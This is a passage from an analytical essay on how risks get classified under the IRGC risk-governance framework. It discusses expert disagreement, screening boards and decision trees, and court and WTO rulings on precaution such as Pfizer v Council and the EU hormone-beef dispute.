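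These tests are most useful when the standards are older than the dispute, as they were for bisphenol A. They are much less useful for the jacket coating, because a toxicologist who thinks that ninety days is too short for a rat test is challenging the accepted standard. The board can't hold the violation against her without deciding the point at issue. Biddle and Leuschner's first condition also requires some idea of how bad the harm would be, and their third covers only dissent that favours producers, so campaigners who exaggerated the danger of a harmless product would pass. Biddle and Leuschner claim only that dissent is harmful when all four conditions hold, not that all other dissent is harmless, so a board can't treat passing their test as proof that dissent is legitimate.

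A board can at least require dissenters to write down their reasons. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends that expert committees publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court justices publish dissenting opinions. Readers could then see whether someone who objects to the rat tests has an argument about slow liver damage or only a list of complaints.

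### Which class does a dispute point to?

If an honest dispute remains after the board has set aside the paid-for dissent, the board still doesn't know that the risk is ambiguous, because disagreement among experts can also support calling it complex or uncertain. Renn expects major scientific dissent about complex risks too, but he treats it as interpretative ambiguity when the public hears one expert say there is "nothing to worry about" and another say the opposite. The observer who listened to A, B and C called the process uncertain because their estimates were so far apart.

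The length of a dispute doesn't show whether the risk is ambiguous. A dispute about a complex risk may last decades if the illness takes decades to appear. A risk can also be uncertain without any dispute. If two toxicologists agree that nobody has tested a coating, they have nothing to argue about, but they know almost nothing about its effects.

Climate change has been classified in different ways. Klinke and Renn group it with risks whose likelihood and damage are high and relatively well known, but which people ignore because the damage comes late. Renn, however, uses climate change as an example of a risk where both the evidence and the values are in dispute. The descriptions may refer to different aspects of the problem, since Klinke and Renn put sudden climate changes in a separate group of very uncertain risks. But a board that knew only that people argue about climate change could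 not tell which description to use.

To do better, the board has to find out what the argument is about. Lempert and colleagues divide a decision problem into four parts, which could serve as a checklist:

- the actions that people could take;
- the factors outside their control;
- the relationships that connect actions and outside factors to outcomes;
- the measures by which people rank the outcomes.

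The board could ask each party to mark the parts where it disagrees with the others. If cyclists and doctors accept the same injury figures and mark only the fourth part, their dispute is about values and the ambiguous label fits. If they mark the second or third part, they disagree about facts.

However, this doesn't separate complex risks from uncertain ones. That distinction depends on whether the available data and methods could narrow the gap between the experts, and experts may disagree about this too. People may also mark the wrong part. Shoppers who want strict limits on pesticides may accept the analysts' low risk estimate but object to bearing any risk for the growers' benefit, or they may not believe the estimate. Renn notes that dissent often comes from mixing values with evidence, and the shoppers may not know whether their own objection is about values or evidence.

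### Must a confident expert give way?

The dispute may be evidence for the experts as well as for the board. Philosophers who study disagreement ask what people should do when an "epistemic peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence, reaches a different conclusion. If both peers should become less sure, an expert who was confident that a risk was simple might have to abandon that label because of the dispute alone.

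Suppose two pathologists examine the same 40 slides of rat liver. One finds damage on 9 slides and the other on 14, and neither had reason beforehand to think she was the better observer. On the conciliatory view, each should move towards the other's figure, because from a neutral standpoint they are equally likely to have made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to governance classes. If one expert is 90% confident that the coating is a simple risk and her peer is only 20% confident, an even compromise is 55%, which is hardly enough to justify routine treatment.

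On the steadfast view, people may sometimes keep their original opinion despite disagreement. One argument is that the slides haven't changed. If damage is visible on 9 of them, the first pathologist read them correctly, and her colleague's error is no reason to move to a figure between their two counts. This may be sound advice for the pathologist, but a board can't use it, because each expert believes they read the evidence correctly.

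Another argument for the steadfast view is that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable conclusion, so two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake. Some philosophers reject this because they think that evidence either supports a claim or doesn't, whoever is looking at it. An expert who uses the argument to go on calling the coating simple has admitted that her colleague's reading of the evidence, on which the risk isn't simple, is also reasonable. She can keep her opinion, but her admission gives the board a good reason not to adopt it.

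In heated disputes, the experts usually deny that they are peers. Suppose an expert thinks that she answers questions like "Is this evidence good enough to call the risk simple?" correctly 80% of the time. She is therefore 80% confident in her answer. Then she learns that a colleague, who judges independently, has given the opposite one. How far her confidence should fall depends on how reliable she thinks he is:

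| How often she thinks he is right | Her confidence after the disagreement |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 80% |

In the first row, she is right and he is wrong in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), and he is right and she is wrong in another 16%, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. In the last row, she thinks his judgment is no better than chance, so his disagreement doesn't change her confidence. If he thinks the same of her, both remain 80% sure of opposite answers, and even on the conciliatory view neither has a reason to become less confident.

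Defenders of the conciliatory view usually reply that a pathologist who doubts a colleague needs a reason independent of their disagreement, such as the colleague's poor training or bad record. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a critic just by judging the critic wrong. Opponents say that some answers are bad enough to justify doubt on their own. If the second pathologist had reported damage on 60 slides when there were only 40, her colleague could reject the count without checking her training or record.

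For the risks that cause the most argument, we have few independent grounds for deciding whether the two sides are peers. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts about an industrial process that has never run. A can point to B's lack of experience with safety valves, and B can answer that such experience makes engineers complacent. Which of them is right depends partly on how dangerous the process is, so judging whether they are peers is again circular, because it requires a view on the risk they dispute.

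The number of experts on each side also matters. If four experts judge independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the board has no opinion of its own, then a three-to-one split means there is a 94% chance that the three are right. A lone dissenter therefore needn't stop the board from calling a risk simple, unless he has noticed something that the others missed. That chance would be lower if the three had learned from the same textbook, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

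### What a dispute can rule out

Excluding the simple class is easier than establishing one of the others, because a risk is simple only if its consequences are obvious, its uncertainty is low and the values involved are undisputed. A well-founded dispute about any of these conditions is enough to show that the risk is not simple.

If the dispute is about values, the board needs to check little more than whether the people in it are sincere. If many cyclists sincerely object to compulsory helmets, the values are controversial, whatever a doctor thinks of the objection.

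If it is about the evidence, the board should be stricter. It can reasonably drop the simple label when the following conditions hold:

- The disputants have seen the same data and heard one another's reasons, and they still disagree.
- Each side includes several people whose competence the other side accepts, or who qualify under a rule older than the dispute.
- The dissenters used methods that could have produced either answer.
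- A substantial disagreement would remain if the board left out all research paid for by parties with a stake in the class.

Without the last condition, a company could change a risk's class just by paying for enough studies. Such research may still be right, and a company's laboratory may be the first to discover something. The board would then have to wait until somebody else confirmed it, which is a real drawback.

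People will argue about these conditions too, but they can sometimes settle the argument without agreeing about the hazard. If a manufacturer denies that its rats were insensitive to oestrogen, a laboratory can check this before anyone agrees about bisphenol A, by giving the rats oestrogen and seeing whether they respond.

The dispute about the jacket coating could well meet all four conditions. The two toxicologists have read the same studies, and each might have respected colleagues who share her view. The regulator would then be right not to treat the coating as a simple risk. But neither toxicologist had suggested doing so, and their disagreement doesn't help the regulator choose between an expert panel and containment.

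## Who assigns the class, and at what stage?

Renn would have the screening board choose between an expert panel and containment before the assessment starts.

### The screening board

Renn calls the board's deliberation a "design discourse". Besides assigning the class, the members choose the policy for assessing the risk, decide how to involve other groups, and set priorities and the conditions for later steps.

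This gives them more power than the word "screening" suggests. Two boards could both call the coating complex, yet one might give the expert panel three years to look for any kind of illness while the other gave it six months to look at the liver. Anyone who checked only the label would miss this difference.

Choosing the board's members is also difficult, because the people who assign the class will often take part in the process that follows. Classing a risk as "complex" leads to a process in which toxicologists do most of the work, while classing it as "ambiguous" opens a wider discussion in which campaign groups have a larger say. This can affect even honest votes, since people who have spent their careers on dose curves tend to notice the problems that dose curves can solve. But a board that excluded everyone with a future role would lose most of the people who understand the evidence.

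If the members can't agree on a class, they can fall back on Renn's compromise, the worst-case analysis of monitoring. Suppose the coating causes liver disease, but only after 15 years. A register of liver patients would reveal the harm far too late for people who had been drinking the water all that time. Monthly measurements of the chemical in rivers would show a rising concentration much sooner, and both toxicologists could support them without agreeing on what the concentration does to a liver. They would still have to decide how high it may rise before sales stop, and the one who trusts the rat tests will probably suggest a higher figure. The compromise therefore works best for hazards that build up slowly and visibly. It would help much less with the new industrial process if a disaster there came without warning.

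### Before or after the appraisal?

Renn is less strict about classifying first than he seems. He allows the class to change as new data come in, and says that the steps of pre-assessment do not always come first in practice. He also wants assessors to describe complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity when they cannot easily validate their results. These passages are consistent if the board assigns a rough class first and the assessors refine it later.

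The 2017 revision puts more weight on the later judgement. IRGC still lists screening as a pre-assessment task, but it describes a risk as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous only after the appraisal, because assessors learn a great deal during that phase. At least one test of the original framework had already used this order. In a chapter on nature-based tourism in Renn and Walker's *Global Risk Governance* (2008), Caroline Kuenzi and Jeff McNeely put the four-way characterisation between the appraisal and the judgement on tolerability.

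Assigning a class early lets the regulator fit the assessment to the risk. Renn notes that a shortened assessment may be enough for a risk that seems less severe, and that in an imminent crisis managers may have to act before any assessment. A regulator that always completed the appraisal before assigning a class could not shorten the assessment or act ahead of it.

However, an early class can also determine which evidence people will find. Imagine that the coating gives 1 person in 2,000 a rare liver disease with no other cause. If the regulator calls the risk simple, it might check the health of only 200 factory workers, and the chance of finding even one case would be about 10%. If an expert panel followed 10,000 residents instead, the chance would be over 99%. After several years of checking only the workers, the regulator would probably have found no cases and would take this as confirmation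 that the risk was simple.

Classifying after the appraisal avoids this mistake only if the appraisal was broad enough. Somebody has to choose the length of the rat tests before they start, and a regulator that orders ninety-day tests has assumed that any damage appears quickly. It has in effect given the coating an unofficial class, and nobody has to defend that choice because the official classification comes later. IRGC reduces the danger by involving stakeholders in pre-assessment and including a study of people's concerns in every appraisal, so the regulator would at least hear that some hikers don't want the jackets.

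IRGC's later order also has a gap. IRGC says that complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks need a different approach to assessment, as well as to evaluation and management. But under this order, no one identifies such a risk until the assessment is over, so the assessors would have to redo part of it.

A regulator could classify a risk twice, first to choose the studies and later to choose the measures. The second classification would be worth little if it merely repeated the first. IRGC warns in the same document about anchoring, the habit of adjusting too little when new information arrives. To counter this, the regulator could ask people who had no part in the first classification to make the second, and show them the evidence before telling them the original label.

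### A decision tree

A board can consider the four classes in stages rather than choose among them all at once. *Adaptive and integrative governance on risk and uncertainty* (Klinke and Renn, 2012) proposes a "governance decision tree", which breaks the handling of a risk into steps and brings in more people where necessary. *Stakeholder and Public Involvement in Environmental Policy Making* (Renn, 2012) describes a similar progression, called an escalator, from simple risks through complex and uncertain ones to ambiguous ones.

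Renn and Klinke (2013), in *A Framework of Adaptive Risk Governance for Urban Planning*, explain how a risk can move between the stages:

- Experts who study a complex risk may discover more uncertainty or ambiguity than the first appraisers expected.
- While officials take precautions against an uncertain risk, more research may reduce the uncertainty and return the risk to the experts.
- A highly ambiguous risk goes to the wider public, whether or not it is also uncertain.

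Under the last rule, ambiguity takes priority, so a board that finds the coating both uncertain and ambiguous need not work out which characteristic dominates. The return from precaution to expert study is also useful because it gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for better tests.

Each step still needs somebody to judge whether the previous one was enough. Renn and Klinke (2014), in *Risk governance*, say that uncertainty is low when adequate scientific models can largely resolve the complexity of a risk. A panel of experts A, B and C would disagree about whether such models exist. A and B would each say that their own model is adequate, and C would say that no model is. If the panel decides by majority, the process never reaches the stakeholders. If one member's doubt is enough to move it on, C can send every case to them. The tree therefore divides the classification into smaller judgements,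 some of them easy, but somebody must still make the hard judgement of whether the models are adequate.

The starting point also matters. If each stage takes a year and the coating begins with agency staff, two years may pass before anyone considers containment. Starting with containment may instead leave the manufacturer waiting two years to learn that an ordinary limit would have been enough.

### Questions in a fixed order

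Marion Dreyer, Ortwin Renn, Andy Stirling and colleagues worked out a more detailed scheme for one field in *Food Safety Governance* (2009). In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority assesses risks from food, while the European Commission and the member states manage them. The scheme adds a screening step that asks about a threat's seriousness, uncertainty and ambiguity:

1. Is the threat certainly and unambiguously serious? If so, managers can move directly to preventing it.
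2. Is it scientifically uncertain? If so, it needs a precautionary assessment.
3. Is it socially or politically ambiguous? If so, it needs an assessment of people's concerns.
4. If none of these applies, it goes to conventional risk assessment.

Unlike the IRGC's categories, these include no separate class for complexity, and they let a sufficiently serious threat skip the usual assessment. The published criteria make an objection easier to state, because a manufacturer who disliked the outcome could point to the question that the screeners had answered wrongly instead of complaining about their overall impression.

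The sequence also makes conventional assessment the default. A food additive receives one unless someone can show that its risks are uncertain or ambiguous, so the burden of proof falls on those who want different treatment. A scheme that started with precaution and required reasons to relax it would put that burden on the producer, even with the same criteria.

Dreyer and colleagues also proposed an interface body to bring assessors and managers together when they frame a problem and when they evaluate the results. IRGC's revision similarly separates responsibility for appraisal and management but has both groups share pre-assessment and characterisation. The separation is meant to protect the science from political pressure. But choosing a class involves both tasks, because it requires knowledge of the evidence and commits managers to a route. Without a shared body, the assessors could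 make that choice and present it as science, or the managers could make it by writing narrow terms of reference.

### The pull towards calculable risk

In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues that institutions press experts to present open questions as calculable risks, so he thinks errors of classification are not random. He reserves "risk" for cases in which people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. He calls it uncertainty when people know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities, ambiguity when they dispute the outcomes or how to describe them, and ignorance when they know neither outcomes nor probabilities.

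Officials face pressure to give a number because "the expected harm is 0.3 deaths a year, which is below the limit" is easier to defend to a minister or a judge than "we don't know, and the experts disagree about how little we know," even if the second statement is more accurate. A number also allows the agency to compare the coating with its other cases and close the file.

Stirling illustrates the problem with a survey of 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of different ways of generating energy. Individual studies gave surprisingly narrow ranges, but together they showed no clear consensus. A minister who had read any one of them would have thought the risks well known. The real situation was therefore like that of A and B, who are each confident of a different answer.

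His remedy is for experts to give plural and conditional advice, setting out several reasonable interpretations and what each depends on. For the coating, a board might report that the risk is complex if ninety-day tests can detect slow damage and uncertain if they can't. This describes the evidence more honestly than either label alone. It also makes clear that the official who then chooses a label is deciding how to act while the question is still open, and can't claim that science required the choice.

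The official still has to choose, and plural advice may give a timid or biased official more freedom to pick the convenient answer. Stirling's account of the pressure is also more convincing for routine decisions than for public scandals, because an agency that has just missed a poisoning may well exaggerate its ignorance about the next chemical.

### Are the classes only ideal types?

Marjolein van Asselt, a Dutch scholar of risk governance, made the charge of rigidity that Renn acknowledges. One could accept every definition of the classes and still agree with her. Farmers may know more than toxicologists about how a pesticide drifts across a complex landscape, so assessing a complex risk can require stakeholders. A dispute about values may also require experts, because people can't sensibly debate who should bear a harm without knowing who suffers it.

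Renn replies that the scheme distinguishes ideal cases and is not a strict recipe. An ideal case is a simplified example to compare real cases with. On this reading, a board would judge the coating's risk to be mostly like the uncertain case and somewhat like the complex one, and combine parts of both routes.

That answers van Asselt's objection fairly well and also makes the circularity less serious, because a wrong class does less damage if it is only a guide to procedure. But the class then explains less of how a risk is handled. If a board can class a risk as uncertain and still send it to an expert panel, the important decision is to depart from the scheme, and the scheme has no rule for departures. A manufacturer may find it harder to challenge a loosely applied class than a strict one, since the board can always say that the class was only a guide.

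Renn, the framework's author, continued to work with its critics. For Renn and Walker's collection, van Asselt and Ragnar Löfstedt wrote a review that called for rethinking and further simplification. Van Asselt and Renn's *Risk governance* (2011) then presented principles for risks that involve "uncertainty, complexity, and/or ambiguity". As the "and/or" indicates, these principles can apply to a mixed risk without anyone first deciding which characteristic is dominant. But principles give less guidance than routes do. An official who knows that a process should be inclusive may still not know whether to invite twelve toxicologists or two hundred residents.

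### Who is likely to err, and in which direction?

The following table compares a mixed board with four other possible classifiers. The last column is a judgement based on their incentives, and particular institutions may behave differently.

| Classifier | Knowledge | Interest | Accountability | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory agency | Past cases, rules and inspection records | Manageable work and no scandals | To ministers, parliament and courts | Prefers classes that fit its existing staff and procedures |
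| Scientific committee | The research and its weaknesses | Research funding and professional standing | Mainly to other scientists | Overuses "complex" and overlooks disputes about values |
| Legislature | Voters' concerns, but few technical details | Re-election | To voters | Overuses "simple" until a scandal, then "uncertain" or "ambiguous" |
| Mixed board | Several kinds, if members share what they know | The conflicting interests of its members | Unclear unless a law defines it | Chooses a label that everyone can tolerate, or none |
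| Producer | The product, including unpublished tests | Sales and low costs | To owners and customers, and to courts if harm occurs | Overuses "simple" |

A producer, whether it makes jackets or AI models, often has the best data for classifying a risk but also the worst incentives. Renn observes that industrial risk managers look for the most efficient way to deal with a risk, which is reasonable in a company but can favour the class that costs it least. But an established manufacturer, for example, might be glad to see a rival's new coating classed as uncertain.

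A biased classifier can still provide information, but a company's admission against its own interest is much stronger evidence than its reassurance. Suppose a producer says "simple" about 95% of the risks that are simple and 80% of the ones that aren't. If a board starts out thinking a risk is equally likely to be simple or not, hearing "simple" should make it only 54% confident that the risk is simple, because the producer usually says so either way. Hearing "not simple" should make it 80% confident that the risk isn't simple, because the producer says this about 20% of the risks that aren't simple and only 5% of those that are.

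Unlike the legislature, the scientific committee understands the evidence but has no special authority on values. It also has interests, and IRGC warns that hidden agendas, including those of experts, can determine the outcome of an evaluation. IRGC also warns that too much inclusion can lead to inertia, which is the main danger for a mixed board. If every member can block a label, the coating stays on or off the market, as it was when the board first met.

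Each option in the table has at least one weakness, so it makes sense to divide the work. A legislature could set the criteria before a case comes up, and the producer could be required to hand over its data. A scientific committee could then report which classes the evidence allows and on what assumptions, and a board or agency could choose among them and give its reasons in public. This would take longer than a decision by one official, and it would be wasteful where the risk is not in dispute, as with seat belts. Its advantage for a contested risk is that no group both supplies the evidence and judges its quality.

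Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(3)* (2019), a blog post on the framework, praises it for asking regulators to be transparent and accountable when they choose problems as well as when they fix them, but notes that it does not explain how. This is a gap for the screening board, because voters and courts can't hold a board to account if it answers to nobody in particular, however diverse its members are.

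### Who picks the board?

If four members of a nine-person board think the coating's risk is complex and four think it is uncertain, whoever appoints the ninth member chooses the class. This is the regress in practice, and naming more kinds of stakeholder doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide how many seats each kind gets.

To make the process fair, Renn says, organisers should try to involve government, business, science and civil society, help them all participate actively, and give them equal opportunities to speak. They should also make vested interests transparent and watch for participants who would benefit if the process collapsed. For example, a manufacturer whose coating is already on sale may benefit from prolonging the argument about seats.

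He also explains that people accept a rule for selecting which risks deserve attention only if they agree on its goal and on what present knowledge implies for that goal. A board can often meet the first condition, because both toxicologists want safe drinking water. It can't meet the second condition in a second-order dispute, because the toxicologists disagree about what present knowledge implies.

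So a fair procedure can stop the regress without establishing that the class is right. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished a fair lottery from a criminal trial. In a fair lottery, the procedure makes the result just because there is no other standard for who ought to win. A trial has a separate standard, whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a perfectly fair trial can convict an innocent person. Classifying the coating as complex or uncertain is like a trial, because whether the ninety-day tests can detect slow damage doesn't depend on how the board chose its members.

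People may still have good reason to accept the result, as they accept verdicts, because the alternative is to argue forever or let the strongest party decide. Renn reports evidence that participants in well-run processes come to trust one another and have confidence in how officials manage the risk. This is evidence of acceptance, which a board could earn while being wrong about the rats. He also believes inclusive procedures lead to better decisions, which is plausible where they bring in facts that officials lack. His test of a good decision is whether the participants checked all claims against "commonly agreed standards of validation", but in the disputes that matter most here, the participants share no such standards.

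Fairness matters more when the proposed class is "ambiguous". If residents disagree about whether waterproof jackets are worth polluting a river, their testimony is direct evidence of a dispute over values, and a board that excluded them could easily miss it.

A regulator can also reduce any one side's power over appointments. It could set up a permanent board before it learns of the coating, so that nobody can choose members for their views on it. Or it could draw up a long list of qualified people, let the manufacturer and the environmental group each strike out a few names, and pick members from the rest by lot. Both methods make it harder for a side to get the answer it wants through appointments, though neither shows who is right about the tests.

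### The round tables in Basel

The closest documented case to a screening board at work is in Basel County, Switzerland. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* describes how the county used round tables to draw the lines between acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks. A professional mediator sought consensus among industry, administrators, county officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups. They found it difficult, but eventually agreed on lines that would apply only for a limited time, and agreed to tighten the standards if better ways of reducing the risks became available.

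The participants had strong opposing interests and still reached a decision, which is encouraging for a mixed board. The time limit probably helped, since an environmentalist who thought a line too generous knew it would come up again.

But the round tables decided how much risk to tolerate, and did not assign governance classes. People can bargain over tolerance. If industry will accept a limit of 10 and its neighbours want 2, they can settle on 5 without anyone changing their mind about the facts. A board can't compromise in the same way on whether a study is reliable. It can assign the coating to a mixture of two routes, but that is a compromise about what to do, and the toxicologists will still disagree about the rat study.

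Most tests of the framework have instead been case studies by researchers. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* reports that researchers tested it through short studies of subjects such as genetically modified organisms, tourism and the European gas supply. In Renn and Walker's collection, Norio Okada and colleagues applied it retrospectively to a conflict over a barrage on Japan's Nagara River. Such studies can show whether the categories help a researcher organise a case. They are a poor test of a screening board, because a researcher looking back at a conflict doesn't have to persuade the manufacturer and the campaigners to accept a label while both could still gain from a different one.

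## What happens when the class is challenged in court?

The manufacturer of the jacket coating could sue a regulator that ordered containment, and a country whose exporters lose a market can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The judges must then rule on the state of knowledge while scientists still dispute it. Unlike a screening board, they can't wait until everyone tolerates the same label.

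Judges don't use the IRGC's four classes, but they similarly ask whether the evidence is good enough for an ordinary risk assessment or whether the authorities may rely on precaution. Their task is narrower than the board's because they usually review a choice somebody else has made.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

European farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Some doctors feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. Human medicines from the same family might then stop working.

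Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed in January 1998, and the European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. In July the committee concluded that using virginiamycin in feed posed no real and immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December the EU's Council of Ministers nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives across the EU. The ministers planned to review the decision after two years, according to The Irish Times' *EU bans four antibiotic products in animal feed*. Ireland's agriculture minister said he supported the ban because evidence of a link with resistant infections was "emerging".

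Pfizer sued the Council in the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) and asked it to suspend the ban in the meantime. The court's president refused in June 1999. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he found that a rise in resistance couldn't be ruled out and that its consequences could be very serious.

The court gave its final judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* on 11 September 2002. It rejected all of Pfizer's complaints, which, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), included errors in assessing the risk, misuse of the precautionary principle and a failure to give proper reasons.

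The court held that the committee's advice did not bind the Council, because scientists have expertise but no democratic mandate. But a public authority that departs from such advice must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The Council had met this requirement partly by accepting some of the committee's findings and drawing a different conclusion from them.

### Between conjecture and proof

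On the same day, the court upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), applying the same test for precaution. Authorities can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or serious, and before anyone falls ill. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

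The court needed the lower limit because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. If authorities could ban everything they couldn't prove safe, they could ban every additive. For the jacket coating, a general fear that new chemicals might damage the liver would be conjecture. A ninety-day study that found liver damage in some rats would probably be enough, even if it was too short to estimate the risk to people. Somebody still has to judge whether the study is "adequate" backing, and the toxicologists may disagree about that too.

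Judges mostly defer to the authorities. The Court of First Instance said that in complex technical matters it would look only for manifest errors, misuse of power and decisions that clearly exceeded the authorities' discretion, and would not replace the authorities' assessment of the facts with its own.

Suppose 100 qualified toxicologists read the file on the coating, and 60 think the evidence is good enough for an ordinary assessment while 40 think it is too weak. Judges who followed the majority would overturn a decision to treat the risk as uncertain. Judges who overturned a decision only if fewer than 10 of the 100 could accept it would uphold this one, but they would also have upheld the opposite decision. Under the second rule, the regulator's original choice would survive any split from 10–90 to 90–10.

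Deference lets a court decide the case without saying which toxicologist is right, but it also means that a lawsuit does little to correct a poor classification unless the mistake is obvious.

In return for this freedom, the court required authorities to examine all the relevant aspects of a case impartially and to obtain as thorough a risk assessment as the circumstances allow from excellent, independent and transparent advisers. Judges can check compliance with these requirements more easily than the biology of resistant bacteria. But the court applied them flexibly. The Council had banned bacitracin zinc without first consulting the scientific committee about it. The court said this was allowed only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity, but it upheld the ban.

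The court also considers only the information that was or should have been available when the authority acted. If scientists proved tomorrow that virginiamycin in feed had always been harmless, the ban would still have been lawful in 1998. A judgment in the regulator's favour means the class was defensible at the time, though it may still be wrong.

### The uncertainty paradox

Marjolein van Asselt, who criticised the IRGC scheme as too rigid, also studied the Pfizer case with the legal scholar Ellen Vos. *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (van Asselt and Vos, 2006) uses the case to examine how authorities contradict themselves when dealing with uncertain risks: they invoke precaution because science can't give a conclusive answer, yet turn to science for conclusive evidence that precaution is justified.

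Traces of the paradox are easy to find in *Alpharma*. The court treated risk as a matter of probability and told authorities to decide what probability of harm society will not accept, then find out whether the product exceeds it. But it also accepted that the data may be too poor for a full assessment. If the limit is 1% and the only evidence is expert C's estimate of a 0.1% to 90% chance of disaster, nobody can say whether the process exceeds the limit. An authority that had to show that it does would have to claim more knowledge than it has.

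The contradiction is only partial, because evidence of a reason to worry is different from proof of harm. The smell of gas, for example, is good evidence that people should leave a house, even though it doesn't prove that the house is about to explode. The court asked for evidence of a reason to worry and said plainly that it did not require proof of harm.

In practice, the paradox comes more from incentives than from logic. A ministry's lawyers know that a weak scientific case may lose, so they are tempted to present a suspicion as a finding. The manufacturer's lawyers will attack every gap in the evidence, even though those gaps are the reason for precaution. Both sides then argue as if the uncertain risk were an ordinary risk that had been measured badly.

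Van Asselt and Vos, in *Wrestling with uncertain risks*, call for a sharp distinction between uncertain risks and simple ones that can be calculated with statistics. They warn of "organized irresponsibility", in which a society has plenty of institutions and procedures but is still unprepared for surprises. In an earlier article on Pfizer, *The Precautionary Principle in Times of Intermingled Uncertainty and Risk*, they argued for building information about uncertainty into regulation. For the coating, the agency might tell the court exactly what a ninety-day test can't detect, and the judge could treat this as support for precaution instead of a weakness in the agency's case. That would work only for gaps that scientists can name, so it would not help with the part of uncertainty that Renn calls ignorance, which includes dangers nobody has thought of.

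### The WTO's rule on insufficient evidence

The WTO limits its members' use of health rules to keep out foreign goods. Its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. A country must normally base such measures on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 makes room for precaution where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". A country that relies on it has to meet four conditions:

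1. The evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The state of the evidence determines which rules apply, much as the governance class determines the route. A country that argues that the evidence is insufficient may act sooner, but it must then do research and review the question.

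In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the EU's treatment of genetically modified products. Part of the dispute, known as *EC–Biotech*, concerned nine bans by six member states on products that the EU had already approved. The Policy Research Institute of Japan's agriculture ministry reports that the EU's Scientific Committee on Plants studied the information those states supplied and reaffirmed its view that the products posed no risk, but the bans stayed in force.

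The EU told the WTO that it was defending the right to allow GM organisms onto the market only after a careful risk assessment, according to the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). This was an awkward defence of the nine bans, because the EU's own scientists had assessed the products and found them safe. The WTO panel ruled against the bans in its September 2006 report. It found no indication that the evidence had been insufficient for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply. The bans therefore had to meet the ordinary requirement for a risk assessment, and none was based on an assessment that satisfied it.

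A completed assessment shows only that whoever wrote it thought the evidence was sufficient. Expert A could write an assessment of the industrial process tomorrow that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, and expert C would still say that nobody knows the chance. The advantage of treating a completed assessment as a sign of sufficient evidence is that anybody can check whether one exists.

The scientific findings didn't end the political argument either. In 2004 the Commission proposed that the states lift their bans, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) noted that most member states did not support the proposal. EFSA's experts then looked again and concluded that the five GM organisms still under national bans were unlikely to harm people, animals or the environment, according to Times Higher Education's *EFSA replies to European Commission questions related to GMO safeguard clauses*.

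Some governments probably had other reasons for their bans. The surveys Renn reports suggest that many objections to GM food are not about safety, so more safety data would not remove them. Article 5.7 distinguishes sufficient from insufficient evidence but has no equivalent of the ambiguous class. A government whose voters object because of their values therefore has to claim that the evidence is insufficient, and it will lose if the evidence is sufficient. The EU partly solved this problem in 2015 by allowing member states to restrict the growing of GM crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that the crops are dangerous.

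### Does controversy make the evidence insufficient?

An older dispute concerned the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with six growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO found that the ban lacked a proper risk assessment, and the United States and Canada later imposed trade sanctions. In 2003 the EU adopted a new directive that banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and the other five provisionally under Article 5.7. In its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) dismissed the directive as a repackaging of the old ban.

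A WTO panel agreed in March 2008 that the evidence on the five hormones was not insufficient. JECFA, an international committee of food safety experts, had already assessed them. The panel reasoned that where international standards exist, a country can treat the evidence as insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence calls the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge into question.

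The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, reversed this finding in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008). It agreed that scientific controversy doesn't by itself make evidence insufficient. A country may base its risk assessment on a minority view from a qualified and respected source, so it can often complete an assessment when experts disagree. But the country may act provisionally if a qualified and respected scientist questions whether the evidence supports the conclusions about risk, and that doubt prevents a sufficiently objective assessment.

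This ruling is close to the distinction between first-order and second-order disputes. If two toxicologists trust the same data but estimate the risk differently, a country can choose either estimate and complete its assessment. But if one of them argues convincingly that ninety-day tests provide no evidence about slow liver damage, the country may be able to use Article 5.7.

The Appellate Body also thought that the panel had demanded too much new evidence. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to paradigm shifts. Small advances don't make previously sufficient evidence insufficient, but a country need not wait for a paradigm shift before treating it as insufficient.

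In 1994 Klein and colleagues described a way of measuring oestradiol that was 100 times as sensitive as the usual method, and they found considerably less of the hormone in children before puberty than scientists had assumed. The EU argued that people with such low natural levels might be at greater risk from hormones in meat. One of the WTO panel's experts called the method a "quantum leap", while another, Alan Boobis, questioned the study's validity. The panel noted that nobody had yet validated the method and that the study covered only oestradiol, and it was not convinced that the findings overturned the fundamentals of earlier knowledge. The WTO's Appellate Body said that new evidence didn't have to do that and need only raise doubt about whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment.

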